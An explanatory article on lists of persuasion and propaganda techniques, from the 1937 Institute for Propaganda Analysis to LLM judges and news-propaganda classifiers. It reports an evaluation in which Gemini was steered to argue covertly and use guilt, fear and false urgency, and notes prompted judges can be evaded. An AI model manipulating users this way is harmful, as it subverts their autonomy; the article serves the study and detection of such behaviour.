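# Propaganda Devices, Influence Principles and the Lists Used to Detect AI Manipulation

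## What these inventories are and how AI evaluators use them

An inventory of influence techniques is a list of named ways of getting people to believe or do something, normally with a definition and an example of each. Propaganda analysts, psychologists, logicians and lawmakers drew up many such lists in the twentieth century. Researchers now use similar lists to test AI systems for manipulation. Many of their entries also appear in the older lists, including the guilt trip, the false deadline and the claim that everyone else has already decided.

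In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), people discussed a public policy with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which argued for one side without telling them it was doing so. An LLM judge, a language model instructed to mark whether a text contains a listed technique, then checked every reply for each of eight techniques, including appeals to guilt, appeals to fear and false urgency. A technique that a judge can mark in a single reply is a manipulative cue, and the share of replies with at least one cue is the model's propensity. Propensity was 30.3% when the researchers had told the model to use manipulative cues and 8.8% when they had only given it a side to argue.

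Evaluators measure efficacy separately, without using the list. They compare how much people's beliefs or actions change after talking with the model to the change in a control group. In this study, the control group read static cards with one-sided arguments.

### Four jobs for one list

Judging is one of four uses for such lists. Another is annotation, in which people label passages of text with the names on the list and developers use the labelled passages to train a classifier. The eight cues come from a larger map of techniques in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024). The paper reports that tuning a classifier usually requires 100 to 10,000 labelled examples, and cites one method that did well with 80.

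An LLM judge needs far less preparation, because the list goes into its prompt as a rubric, with definitions and perhaps a few worked examples. El-Sayed and colleagues proposed this use but cautioned that safety classifiers prompted with few or no examples had proved exploitable, which makes them a weak defence against someone determined to get manipulative text past them. This weakness matters more for a filter on a public product than for a count in a laboratory study, where nobody is trying to fool the judge.

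Evaluators can also give the list to the model under test. In what Akbulut and colleagues call explicit steering, the system prompt told Gemini to use specific manipulative cues in pursuit of a covert goal. In non-explicit steering, the prompt gave only the goal and an instruction not to invent misinformation or deceive the participant. The 30.3% above therefore partly measures how well the model follows instructions. The 8.8% is a better guide to what the model does without being told to use those cues, though it was still told to win the argument. Red teamers, who attack a model to find its weak points, can also work from a list, repeatedly trying to elicit techniques such as gaslighting or fearmongering. Developers can instead tell a model to avoid the listed techniques.

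Fourth, the inventories supply wording for prohibitions. Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans, among other things, AI practices that deploy subliminal techniques or exploit people's vulnerabilities, but only where they cause or are likely to cause significant harm. An LLM judge doesn't require evidence of harm and counts each guilt appeal as a cue, whether or not anyone felt guilty. Akbulut and colleagues defend this difference on practical grounds. Before a model's release, its behaviour is what developers can reliably observe, and ethics boards would not let them inflict significant harm on volunteers to test whether the legal threshold had been met.

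### Persuasion, rational persuasion and manipulation

El-Sayed and colleagues divide influence into coercion, exploitation and persuasion. Coercion works through incentives a person cannot resist, such as an imminent physical threat. Exploitation takes unjust advantage of someone's circumstances. Persuasion shapes a person's beliefs or actions in a way they could, at least in theory, resist. It is a neutral term that covers both rational persuasion and manipulation. Deception is the kind of manipulation that creates a false belief.

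They define rational persuasion and manipulation in AI outputs by numbered conditions. Under the first condition, which both share, the system communicates something in a manner likely to convince users to shape, reinforce or change their behaviours, beliefs or preferences. Rational persuasion does this by providing "relevant facts, sound reasons, or other forms of trustworthy evidence". Manipulation instead has two further conditions. The output must exploit cognitive biases and heuristics (the mental shortcuts people use in deciding) or misrepresent information, and it must do so in ways likely to subvert or degrade the autonomy, quality or integrity of the person's decision-making.

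Neither definition mentions intention, although the surrounding discussion of human persuaders does. An evaluator can therefore apply the definitions to a chatbot without first settling whether a chatbot intends anything. The third condition, that playing on a bias must also be likely to make the decision worse, is easier to overlook. A judge that finds an appeal to fear has, at most, evidence for the second condition, and an evaluator who only counts cues is assuming the third.

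The definitions also don't depend on whether the person ends up better or worse off. El-Sayed and colleagues separate process harm, the damage that manipulation does to someone's autonomy as it happens, from outcome harm, which comes from what the person then believes or does. Lists of techniques are tools for finding process harm. Rational persuasion can also lead to outcome harm. For example, someone may accept excellent reasons for giving a child a nutritious meal without any way of knowing that the child is allergic to an ingredient.

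El-Sayed and colleagues concede that rational and manipulative persuasion are hard to separate in practice. Their example is a fitness coach who cites the proven health benefits of exercise while shaming the client's body. The coach cannot be cleanly classified as rational or manipulative, but an evaluator can at least flag the shaming without flagging the evidence. This is a fair argument for working with lists of techniques.

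### Does manipulation have to be hidden?

The 2024 definition also leaves out secrecy. This is a little surprising, since Daniel Susser, one of its many co-authors, had earlier based a definition on it. In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) define manipulation as hidden influence that deliberately exploits weaknesses in someone's decision-making, in a way that the person is not aware of and could not easily become aware of. They argue that when we know about an influence, we can weigh it along with everything else and either discount it or knowingly go along with it, which we cannot do when it is hidden. They suspect that open guilt trips, which look like an exception, are usually covert attempts that failed to stay covert.

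Klenk argues in *(Online) Manipulation* that manipulation need not be hidden. He borrows a case from the philosopher Anne Barnhill in which a father does not want his daughter to visit New York. He openly tells her all weekend that her parents will be sick with fear if she goes, and she feels guilty and cancels. In Klenk's own online example, a marketing expert sees more and more advertisements for baby products as her thirtieth birthday approaches. She knows precisely how the targeting works, but the advertisements still make her doubt her plan not to have children.

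Klenk has an argument that does not depend on such cases. If manipulation must be hidden, then a car salesman who appeals to a buyer's pride has not manipulated him if the buyer sees through the appeal. Whether the salesman manipulated would depend on how alert his customer was, and failing to notice would start to look like the victim's fault. This counts more against requiring successful concealment than against requiring attempted concealment. Klenk reads Susser and colleagues as requiring success, and one of their sentences supports him, but they also write that attempted covertness is central. The guilt-tripping father is a problem for both versions.

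Klenk defines manipulation by carelessness rather than secrecy. On his account, a manipulator wants someone to do, think or feel something, and picks a method without caring whether it reveals to that person any reasons they may have for doing so. Parents of small children often manipulate in this sense, and he suspects that it is often permissible.

Robert Noggle argues in *Manipulation* (2025) that the common feature of all ordinary manipulation is that it induces a mistake. Akbulut and colleagues borrow his phrase for the result, a "faulty mental state". Werner's *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation* (2024) classes Noggle's account among theories that focus on what the influencer intends to bring about in the other person's attitudes, so the target's reaction does not settle whether manipulation occurred. The subject is still disputed. De Marco and Davies, in *Journal of Practical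 Ethics new content alert*, introduce an exchange on it between Noggle and Shlomo Cohen and promise comments by four more authors in March 2027.

The choice of theory determines what goes on an evaluator's list, so evaluators cannot wait for philosophers to settle on one. Suppose a chatbot openly tells a user that skipping a visit to her mother would be selfish. If manipulation must be hidden, the remark does not qualify. On Klenk's account, it depends on whether the remark was chosen with any care for showing her a reason, which is an odd test to apply to a language model. On Noggle's, it depends on whether feeling guilty would be a mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), an entry that Noggle wrote and revised in March 2026, allows that making someone feel guilty may not be manipulative if what they prefer to do is seriously immoral. The LLM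 judge marks the remark as an appeal to guilt without resolving these questions.

The same entry notes that peer pressure, nagging and guilt trips are hard to miss. A strict rule that manipulation must be covert would therefore remove many everyday examples from the list, and it would add others. Susser and colleagues think a cafeteria that puts healthy food at eye level is plausibly manipulating its customers, because the arrangement works outside their awareness. By that standard, the best candidates for an AI list are defaults and anchoring (the pull of the first figure or suggestion a person meets). Both appear in the 2024 map, but neither is among the eight cues, which tend to be things a judge can find in the wording of a reply. Someone who thinks manipulation is essentially hidden could fairly complain that the judge looks for what is easy to find and misses hidden influence.

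### Five questions for any inventory

The older lists differ a great deal in origin and quality, so the same questions are worth putting to each of them.

1. How was it compiled? El-Sayed and colleagues reviewed the literature, held workshops with academics from fields including philosophy, linguistics, neuroscience and economics, and kept only entries with clear links to persuasion in published work. They say plainly that the result is not comprehensive. A procedure like this favours whatever psychologists have already studied, and a technique peculiar to conversation with machines would have had little literature to get it in. The absence of a technique from the list is therefore weak evidence that it does not matter.

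2. What unit does it describe: a phrase, a message, a conversation or a relationship? An annotator can often find a threat in one sentence. Nagging takes several messages by definition. Threatening to withdraw one's friendship, which the Stanford entry calls emotional blackmail, presupposes a friendship. Akbulut and colleagues had participants exchange at least five turns with the model, yet the judge's propensity score counts individual replies. El-Sayed and colleagues, for their part, worry most about long interactions in which persuasion proceeds by small and sometimes unnoticeable steps. A list whose unit is the single reply could record none of those steps.

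3. Are its names neutral or accusing? "Appeal to fear" describes what a speaker does, and a doctor's honest warning fits it. "Fearmongering" means exaggerating or inventing a danger, so nobody can apply the word properly without knowing how large the danger is. The Stanford entry separates the question of which influences are manipulative from the question of when and why manipulation is wrong. An accusing name answers both at once, often before anyone has checked the facts. A neutral name leaves the checking to be done and will catch a good deal of blameless speech in the meantime.

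4. Can people apply it consistently? Inter-annotator agreement measures how far independent annotators mark the same passages with the same labels. On clear positive and negative examples, which between two and five professors had labelled, the judge of Akbulut and colleagues was right 94.8% of the time. On a deliberately hard set, made up of replies that an earlier version of the judge had flagged, its accuracy against human raters fell to 57.3%. Experts also labelled a small sample of the hard cases. On Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, the experts and the judge reached 0.15, and the experts and laypeople −0.046. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the judge has captured a more stable, if conservative, idea of the cues. An alpha of 0.15 is thin support for that. The other figure seems to me the more troubling one to build on, small sample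 or not: on hard cases, experts and ordinary readers could not agree on what a guilt appeal or a false promise looks like.

5. Do its entries work? Published evidence that a technique persuades mostly comes from people influencing people. The 2024 map's entry on negative emotions, for instance, cites research by Antonetti and colleagues in which stronger anticipated guilt led to higher compliance. With a chatbot the result may be different. In the policy chats that Akbulut and colleagues analysed, appeals to guilt or fear went with less belief change, not more. That is a correlation, and a model may well resort to guilt when a conversation is already going badly, but it is enough to stop anyone from reading a high cue count as a sign of a persuasive machine.

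## The seven propaganda devices of 1937

In the autumn of 1937, a group of American academics founded the Institute for Propaganda Analysis in New York to teach the public how to recognise propaganda. It started with $10,000 from the Good Will Fund of Edward Filene, a department-store owner who had died that year. The Institute (1938) told its first subscribers that people could suppress propaganda, answer it with propaganda of their own, or analyse it to see how much truth it held. Suppression by federal law would violate the Constitution, so the Institute chose analysis. It defined propaganda as any opinion or action deliberately designed to influence other people towards predetermined ends, which covers vaccination campaigns as well as fascist rallies.

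The Institute published the seven devices in its second monthly bulletin, in November 1937, under the title "How to Detect Propaganda". The article was unsigned, but *Authorship and Origins of the Seven Propaganda Devices* (Sproule, 2001) attributes it to Clyde Miller, a journalist who taught at Columbia University's Teachers College and ran the Institute. The Institute's papers show that Miller wrote the first five issues, and his assistant Violet Edwards Lavine credited him alone with the seven devices. Time, reporting the Institute's launch, called him "one of the most skillful propagandists of his time".

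Miller took the list from his lectures. An earlier version, which he probably finished in autumn 1936, had only six devices. It lacked plain folks, and transfer was called "flag waving". Sproule thinks that in 1937 Miller badly needed copy for the new bulletin and adapted what he already had. Nobody had counted how common the devices were, so Miller was relying on his own judgement as a teacher and publicist when he called them the "seven common propaganda devices".

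The list spread partly because it was short. Edgar Dale, a media educator on the Institute's board, congratulated Miller on reducing complicated fallacies to terms a fourteen-year-old could understand. The sociologist Robert Lynd, another board member, was less impressed and passed on a student's complaint that the article read like "a high-school freshman's attempt to brief" a book by Harold Lasswell, the leading academic authority on propaganda.

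### What the seven devices are

All the examples below come from Miller's article.

| Device | What the propagandist does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Name calling | Gives a person, group or idea a bad name, so that people reject it without examining the evidence | Al Smith, attacking Roosevelt: "There can be only one capital, Washington or Moscow" |
| Glittering generality | Attaches a "virtue word", so that people approve without examining the evidence | "Social justice" or "the right to work" as a reason to back a labour programme |
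| Transfer | Carries the prestige of something revered over to something else | A cartoon in which Uncle Sam disapproves of a budget for unemployment relief |
| Testimonial | Uses someone's endorsement or condemnation | "When I feel tired, I smoke a Camel and get the grandest 'lift'" |
| Plain folks | Wins confidence by seeming ordinary | A candidate raids the kitchen cupboard for apple pie in front of reporters |
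| Card stacking | Omits, distorts, over-emphasises or invents facts | A publicity "build-up" that turns a mediocre candidate into an intellectual titan |
| Band wagon | Urges people to follow the crowd | "Don't throw your vote away. Vote for our candidate. He's sure to win" |

Miller thought that all seven worked by appealing to emotion instead of reason, and the list has no other unifying principle. Name calling and glittering generalities are clearly a pair, since both use a word in place of evidence. The other definitions are looser. The definition of testimonials is circular, since it describes a device in which the propagandist "makes use of testimonials". The band wagon, which closely resembles what Cialdini later called social proof, covers everything from a slogan to a parade of a million men.

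Miller used "card stacking" to cover lies, censorship, false testimony, red herrings and half-truths. He admitted that it was the hardest of the seven devices to detect, either because the propagandist does it skilfully or because "we lack the information necessary to nail the lie". A reader can find a virtue word or an endorsement on the page, but has to know what the writer left out to find an omission. An LLM judge that sees only a chatbot's reply has the same difficulty, even with a good definition of card stacking.

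### Marking the devices in a speech

*The Fine Art of Propaganda* (1939) made the most substantial use of the list. In it, the sociologist Alfred McClung Lee and the anthropologist Elizabeth Briant Lee applied the devices to the radio addresses of Charles Coughlin, a Catholic priest with a large national audience. The Institute chose him as a fairly typical case of an American borrowing anti-democratic methods from abroad.

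The Institute also designed a pictogram for each device, which analysts could insert in a speech wherever the device occurred. *The Iconography of Propaganda Analysis* reprints the Lees' explanations of the symbols and marks up a later political text in the same way, which it calls "micro-analysis". Researchers who train classifiers on news text now annotate it in much the same way, using a scheme of 18 labels.

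The Coughlin book won praise from social scientists. Sproule reports that Leo Lowenthal and Norbert Guterman, who wrote their own study of agitators, credited the Lees with bringing out some important rhetorical devices. He also notes that the seven categories overlap, which made them useless for the quantitative content analysis that Lasswell was developing.

Al Smith's nine-word remark about Washington and Moscow shows how the devices can overlap. Miller filed it under name calling, because it implies that Roosevelt is a Communist. An annotator could as easily mark it as transfer, since Smith borrows the prestige of the national capital for his own side. Another might choose card stacking, because Smith leaves out every position between his own and Stalin's. Each reading is reasonable, and Miller gave no rule for choosing among them. A discussion group can talk about all three, but anyone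 who wanted to report how often Coughlin used name calling would need such a rule.

### Whether the lessons protected anyone

Sproule cites an estimate that, within a few years, a million schoolchildren were using the methods of the Institute for Propaganda Analysis. Students at a Bronx high school wrote a play called "Snow White and the Seven Propaganda Devices". More than 400 schools, colleges and universities joined what the Institute called an experimental study programme, which supplied many of the suggestions in its teaching materials.

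Miller argued for all this teaching on the grounds that we are fooled by propaganda "chiefly because we don't recognize it when we see it". If he was right, people who learned to recognise propaganda should have become harder to fool.

Osborn (1939) tested this hope in *An experiment in teaching resistance to propaganda*, his doctoral dissertation at the State University of Iowa. In a journal article that year, quoted in *The NEA's de-emphasis of propaganda in its promotion of critical thinking* (2016), he concluded that people could score high on the usual measures of both knowledge and intelligence and still be "highly susceptible to propaganda influences". Some later writers on critical thinking nonetheless count the experiment as a success. Both views can be right if students got better at analysing propaganda on paper but were still moved by it.

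In 1944, Rex Collier studied a more direct question, which was how propaganda affects the attitudes of people who have critically examined it. Sproule cites his paper, among others, for the finding that the seven devices "did not reliably prevent" attitude change. Sproule gives no figures, and his wording allows for a modest benefit. But the finding counts against Miller's diagnosis, because a reader who has just critically examined propaganda has certainly recognised it.

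In 1937 the National Council for the Social Studies, a department of the main American teachers' association, devoted its yearbook to *Education Against Propaganda*. According to *The NEA's de-emphasis of propaganda in its promotion of critical thinking*, contributors to the council's 1942 yearbook considered teaching students to recognize propaganda techniques too narrow because it had not made them less susceptible. Two of the contributors, Howard Anderson and Hilda Taba, cited Osborn. Taba also objected that lessons in resistance were merely negative, since they did little to help students build sound arguments of their own.

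Sproule puts more weight on politics. He argues that because the country was at war, teachers preferred exercises on premises and conclusions in hypothetical cases, so students did not examine the country's leading persuaders. Both explanations are probably partly true. There was real evidence against the lessons, but many people already had other reasons to drop them when it appeared.

The modern successor to these lessons is inoculation, which exposes people to a weakened form of a persuasive attack before they meet the real one. *The Role of Humor in Inoculation Theory* explains that, unlike ordinary literacy training, inoculation depends on threat, the recognition that one's own position is vulnerable. Some researchers want it to give what *Processing of misinformation as motivational and cognitive biases* calls "broad-spectrum immunity", protection that is not tied to a particular claim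 or topic, which Miller had also hoped his seven devices would provide. In *Assessing inoculation's effectiveness in motivating resistance to conspiracy propaganda*, the treatment made American and Finnish participants equally resistant to a conspiracy video. More analytical thinking did not explain the effect, which fits poorly with Miller's belief that such lessons protect people by getting them to reason calmly. An old objection is that these warnings may also make people suspicious of true content. Because people who distrust everything would also resist a conspiracy video, a trial has to include honest messages to tell the difference. A different kind of lesson partly avoids the problem by teaching students to find good information, which blanket distrust would not help them do. Genetic Literacy Project's *Social media gullibility* (2026) describes six hours of such teaching in Nebraska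 high schools that nearly doubled students' ability to locate good information, compared with a control group.

### Truth and cynicism

Critics complained that the devices could not separate good propaganda from bad. One of Miller's own examples supports them. Under name calling he listed the argument "Hugo Black is or was a Klansman. Take him out of the Supreme Court." Black, whom Roosevelt had just appointed, really had belonged to the Ku Klux Klan in the 1920s, and that was surely relevant to whether he should be a judge. Miller objected that the speaker jumped from the name to the verdict without looking at the evidence. His objection to the reasoning is fair, but a student who labeled the argument "name calling" would not learn from the label whether the charge against Black was true.

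Before the list existed, the psychologist Leonard Doob (1935), who later joined the Institute's advisory board, wrote that simple emotional appeals and statistics could both serve good purposes as well as bad. He thought that the "falsity" people ascribe to propaganda was often just the judgement of whoever was classifying it. The American Historical Association's *What Is Propaganda?* (1944) offered readers a test that the seven devices lack. After establishing that something is propaganda, they should ask "Is it true?" and compare independent reports.

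The Institute for Propaganda Analysis never claimed that spotting a device was enough to judge a piece of propaganda. In December 1937 it told subscribers to suspend judgement until they had the essential facts, and allowed that a propagandist might have supplied them all. It reprinted a test by Sam Tucker, an Illinois newspaper columnist, who replaced every fine-sounding word he could not define with "blah". One politician's sentence became "True blah does not start as a blah blah". Tucker's test is good at exposing vagueness, but it would not catch a precise lie. The Institute also asked readers to judge separately whether a piece of propaganda served a socially useful end. This was sensible advice, but it left readers to do the hardest part of the work without help from the list.

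The charge of cynicism did more damage. Board members had sometimes worried that students who learned to label language as propaganda would become sceptical of everything. After war broke out in Europe, the Institute kept analysing British as well as Nazi propaganda, and the columnist Max Lerner accused it of turning Americans into a "nation of amateur detectives" whose indecision helped Hitler. Lewis Mumford made similar criticisms.

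Lerner's complaint seems inconsistent with the experiments. If the lessons barely changed what people believed, they could hardly have paralysed a nation. Both may be right if people detect propaganda selectively. Doob remarked that it is easy to notice propaganda one disagrees with, and a student who had learned the seven labels could apply them only to the other side's propaganda.

The Institute's answer to this criticism was probably the best part of its programme. It warned that studying other people's propaganda makes the student smug, and told group members to catch themselves using the devices. It also had them write short autobiographies about what they believed, who they had got their beliefs from and how long they had held them. It answered the wider charge that analysis undermined good causes by saying that socially desirable propaganda "will not suffer from such examination".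 But when it suspended its work in January 1942, it explained that opponents of the government's war effort could misuse dispassionate analyses, which conceded much of what Lerner had said.

*Glittering Generalities* (2024), which draws on the Institute's archives, argues that the Institute used scientific-sounding language to mask propagandistic aims and confused its progressive politics with democracy. The list of devices only weakly supports this criticism, because Miller took examples of name calling from both the conservative Hearst press and the Communist *Daily Worker*, and he treated both "the right to work" and "social justice" as glittering generalities. The criticism is stronger when applied to the Institute's test of whether propaganda conformed to democratic principles, because the Institute defined democracy to include the freedom to join organisations that promote better working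 standards, which was a contested political position in 1937.

### A speaker, a crowd and a text

Miller wrote his definitions for the age of radio and the mass meeting. His propagandist acts on "us" as a group, and for the Band Wagon device he hires a hall or fills a stadium. He appeals to people as Catholics, farmers or housewives because he cannot know them individually. The Institute for Propaganda Analysis had students paste speeches and advertisements into a workbook and underline the devices, which works when everyone receives the same text and the text does not change. It also told them to ask who the propagandist was and whether his interests matched their own.

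In one of its exercises, which came closer to conversation, two or three members of a discussion group sat to one side, listened to the others argue, and afterwards reported which devices they had heard. These observers could have caught a speaker calling someone a Red, but they had no name for the tactic of noticing that the label had not persuaded a listener, asking her what she was afraid of, and basing the next appeal on her answer.

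## Propaganda labels for training text classifiers

About eighty years after Miller drew up his list, computer scientists used it to train software. For *Fine-Grained Analysis of Propaganda in News Articles* (Da San Martino, Yu and colleagues, 2019), professional annotators marked the exact words in which news articles used propaganda techniques. The later projects described below all extend the paper's labels or reuse its news articles.

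Researchers previously trained classifiers on labels for whole news outlets, so every article from a disreputable site counted as propaganda. These labels took little work to produce but were often wrong, since such sites also run ordinary news and respectable newspapers sometimes push an agenda. *SemEval-2021 Task 6* (Dimitrov, Bin Ali and colleagues, 2021) describes one such classifier that did well only on outlets in its training data. Labels on exact words also let the software show readers why it flagged an article.

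Da San Martino and colleagues used professional annotators instead of crowdworkers because, in preliminary experiments, the average annotator was unlikely to see even blatant propaganda in a text they agreed with. Doob had noted the same tendency in the 1930s. The professionals worked through a flowchart of questions and were told to look for techniques and ignore the message.

### From 69 techniques to 18

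The scheme draws on Miller's seven devices, at least 24 techniques in a handbook on argument by Anthony Weston, and the 69 that Wikipedia listed in May 2019. Da San Martino and colleagues kept only the techniques that occur in journalism and that an annotator can judge from the text alone, which left 18. They had 451 articles annotated, and the final corpus contains 7,485 instances of these techniques.

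| Technique | What the annotators mark | Instances |
|---|---|---|
| Loaded language | Words with strong emotional force | 2,547 |
| Name calling or labelling | A label that the audience hates, fears or admires | 1,294 |
| Repetition | The same message, over and over | 767 |
| Exaggeration or minimisation | Making something seem larger or smaller than it is | 571 |
| Doubt | Questioning someone's credibility | 562 |
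| Appeal to fear or prejudice | Making people anxious about the alternative | 367 |
| Flag-waving | Playing on feeling for a nation or group | 330 |
| Causal oversimplification | Naming one cause where there are several, including scapegoating | 233 |
| Slogans | A short, striking phrase | 172 |
| Appeal to authority | Treating a claim as true only because some authority supports it | 169 |
| Black-and-white fallacy | Presenting two options, or only one, when there are more | 134 |
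| Thought-terminating cliché | A stock phrase that closes discussion, such as "it is what it is" | 95 |
| Whataboutism | Accusing an opponent of hypocrisy instead of answering | 76 |
| Reductio ad Hitlerum | Linking an idea to people the audience despises | 66 |
| Red herring | Irrelevant material that diverts attention | 48 |
| Bandwagon | Urging people to join in because everyone else has | 17 |
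| Obfuscation | Deliberately unclear wording | 17 |
| Straw man | Refuting a distorted version of an opponent's position | 15 |

Loaded language and name calling make up just over half of the corpus. The count for repetition is inflated because the annotators marked the original statement as well as each repeat.

Of Miller's seven devices, only name calling and the band wagon kept their names. Name calling now also includes flattering labels, so it covers some of what Miller called glittering generalities. Testimonials became part of appeal to authority. Plain folks has no equivalent among the 18.

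Card stacking, Miller's name for omitting, distorting or inventing facts, failed this test and was excluded, because an annotator would have to compare the article with outside sources. Text without a label serves as an example of text that isn't propaganda. If an article makes only true statements in a calm tone but omits every fact that favours the other side, the annotators mark nothing, and the classifier learns that articles like this aren't propaganda.

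Some of the same researchers acknowledge that propagandists select what to tell people, but neither project described here has a label for leaving things out. *Interpretable Propaganda Detection in News Articles* (Yu, Da San Martino and colleagues, 2021) includes "selectively conveying facts" among the techniques propagandists use to convince people. *ProBel* (Kmainasi, Shahroor and colleagues, 2026) lists "selective framing" first among the ways propaganda shapes opinion.

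Annotators also cannot always judge from the text alone, as the rule requires. In a later list of examples, the team illustrates exaggeration or minimisation with Donald Trump's statement that the coronavirus risk to Americans "remains very low". Whether this minimised the risk depends on how large the risk was, and that information is not in the sentence. To mark a straw man, an annotator has to know what the opponent really said, which may be one reason why annotators found only 15.

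### A short passage, marked span by span

A span is the stretch of text that an annotator marks. Here is an invented passage from a local paper:

> The council's reckless bus scheme will wreck the high street. Professor Hale opposes it, and that settles the matter. Either we stop it on Tuesday or the shops close for good. Councillor Dunn, who drives to work himself, calls the scheme green.

An annotator using the 18 labels might mark it like this:

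| Span | Label | Where a colleague might differ |
|---|---|---|
| "reckless" | Loaded language | Might treat it as fair criticism and leave it unmarked |
| "wreck the high street" | Exaggeration | Might mark only "wreck", as loaded language |
| "Professor Hale opposes it" | Appeal to authority | Might want to know what Hale is a professor of |
| "that settles the matter" | Thought-terminating cliché | Might include it in the appeal to authority |
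| "Either we stop it on Tuesday or the shops close for good" | Black-and-white fallacy | Might add an appeal to fear |
| "who drives to work himself" | Whataboutism | Might choose doubt, since it attacks Dunn's credibility |

Suppose that the next town introduced the same scheme a year ago, its shops have done better since, and the writer knows this. Leaving it out is probably the most misleading thing about the passage, but an annotator has no words to mark. The annotator would label the appeal to authority even if Hale had studied high streets for thirty years, so the label does not show whether citing her was a fault.

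### How far the annotators agreed

Da San Martino and colleagues measured agreement with gamma because their annotators had to decide which spans of text to mark as well as how to label them. Many other measures assume that everyone labels the same items, as when two doctors sort the same set of X-rays. Gamma pairs one annotator's spans with the other's to minimize the total mismatch, divides that mismatch by the amount expected from random marking, and subtracts the result from 1. Identical annotations score 1, and annotations that match no better than chance score 0. Gamma can also handle overlapping spans, which are common because writers often use loaded language to express doubt.

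In a pilot, four annotators independently marked six articles. Their agreement, measured by gamma, was only 0.34 for the spans alone and 0.31 when the labels also had to match. The researchers then formed two teams, each with two annotators and a consolidator. The annotators worked independently, then met the consolidator to discuss every instance and agree on a final version. The whole job took 395 working hours, a little under an hour per article.

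Agreement between annotators working independently did not improve. On the full corpus, the two pairs of annotators had gamma scores of 0.30 and 0.34 for spans alone, and 0.24 and 0.28 with labels included. Da San Martino and colleagues call these values low, even though they consider gamma a pessimistic measure. Because including the labels reduced the scores only slightly, they conclude that two annotators who marked the same words usually agreed on the technique. They thought the main problem was that one annotator had missed something.

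The results of the discussions complicate this explanation. In the first stage, the annotators marked 11,122 instances that their partners had not. The teams kept 5,921 of these, or 53%, so in nearly half of the cases they decided that the person who had marked nothing was right. For one annotator, the share kept was only 31%.

If each of the 5,921 instances survived as a separate entry, they would also make up almost four-fifths of the final 7,485. Most of the labels a classifier learns from would then be ones that one of two trained annotators had not marked. Each annotator's agreement with the final version was higher, between 0.42 and 0.76 for spans, but the annotators had helped to decide that version.

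### From "propaganda" to "persuasion"

SemEval is a yearly series of contests in which research teams test their software on the same data. Da San Martino, Barrón-Cedeño and colleagues (2020) enlarged the corpus to 536 articles for *SemEval-2020 Task 11*, a contest they ran on the "Detection of Propaganda Techniques in News Articles". Of the 250 teams that registered, 44 submitted results on the test set.

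Software learns little from 15 examples, so the organisers cut the 18 labels to 14. They merged straw man and red herring with whataboutism, since all three divert attention from the argument, and dropped obfuscation. They also merged bandwagon with reductio ad Hitlerum, because both appeal to an idea's popularity or unpopularity. Merging gives the software more examples of each combined label, but a reader who sees the bandwagon and reductio ad Hitlerum label cannot tell whether the writer claimed that everyone supports a policy or that the Nazis supported it.

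The 2021 contest, which used memes, replaced "propaganda" with "persuasion" in its title. Dimitrov and colleagues also described the previous year's contest as one on "persuasion techniques", although that had not been its title. The definitions barely changed. Name calling was still defined as labelling "the object of the propaganda campaign", and *Detecting Propaganda Techniques in Memes* (2021), a companion paper with the same label counts, kept the word "propaganda".

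The meme scheme had 22 labels. It restored Miller's glittering generalities and transfer, and added smears and appeals to strong emotion. Annotators could apply transfer only to images.

The 2023 SemEval contest had 23 labels and covered news in nine languages. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre published the annotation guidelines as *News Categorization, Framing and Persuasion Techniques* (Piskorski, Stefanovitch and colleagues, 2023). The stated aim in SemEval's invitation to take part was to understand "what makes a text persuasive". Technique labels alone are not enough to determine this, since they contain no information about readers.

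Kmainasi and colleagues use the same 23 labels in 2026 but call them propaganda techniques again, and count a sentence as propagandistic if it contains at least one. The labels include appeals to authority and appeals to values, so "Doctors recommend this vaccine" would count as propaganda if an annotator marked the reference to doctors as an appeal to authority. Yu and colleagues were more careful, calling many of the techniques ethically questionable but allowing that one can see them as "rhetorical expressions that effectively convey the author's opinion".

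Readers can therefore tell little about which techniques are on a list from whether they are called "persuasion" or "propaganda" techniques. But saying that a text uses "four propaganda techniques" is an accusation, whereas a text that uses "four persuasion techniques" could be a good argument.

### How well software finds the techniques

Researchers usually score these systems by F1, which combines precision (the share of the software's markings that were right) with recall (the share of the annotators' markings that the software found). A perfect score is 1, and spans that partly overlap earn partial credit. Suppose the annotators marked "wreck the high street" as exaggeration, and the software marked only "wreck" with the same label. Precision is 1, because the software's span lies entirely inside the annotators' span. Recall is 5/21, because the software marked 5 of the 21 characters,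 and the F1 is 0.38. If the software had labeled "wreck" as loaded language, it would have scored nothing, even though many people would agree with that label.

The best model of 2019 scored 0.23 on the full task of finding spans and naming the techniques. The 2020 contest separated the two steps. The winning teams scored 0.52 for finding spans and 0.62 for naming the technique in spans the organisers had already marked. The team that won the naming step scored 0.77 on loaded language and 0.08 on the merged label for bandwagon and reductio ad Hitlerum.

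Yu and colleagues tested a different system on all 18 techniques, and it scored zero for straw man, red herring, bandwagon and obfuscation. Their test set contained only one straw man and three bandwagons, so these zeros reflect the shortage of examples more than the quality of the software.

Kmainasi and colleagues prompted GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro with the definitions but no examples, and compared the two models with much smaller ones they had trained on annotated data. The test passages came from Arabic and English news and Arabic social media. The table gives F1 scores for deciding whether a passage contains propaganda, which techniques it contains, and where they are.

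| System | English: any? | English: which? | English: where? | Arabic: any? | Arabic: which? | Arabic: where? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always guess the commonest answer | 0.419 | 0.162 | 0.000 | 0.380 | 0.466 | 0.000 |
| GPT-5, prompted | 0.663 | 0.276 | 0.196 | 0.595 | 0.309 | 0.184 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, prompted | 0.661 | 0.284 | 0.218 | 0.553 | 0.297 | 0.200 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained on all the tasks | 0.735 | 0.272 | 0.241 | 0.763 | 0.575 | 0.362 |
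| Llama-3.1-8B, trained as a classifier | 0.732 | 0.392 | – | 0.778 | 0.582 | – |

The small trained models were clearly better than the two prompted models, GPT-5 and Gemini, at deciding whether a passage contained any propaganda. The prompted models named techniques in English as well as the trained Qwen model did, but the Llama classifier did better than all three. In Arabic, both prompted models named techniques less accurately than a program that always gives the most common label, because a few techniques account for nearly all the Arabic propaganda in the data. Asking the prompted models to reason step by step raised GPT-5's Arabic scores and lowered Gemini's.

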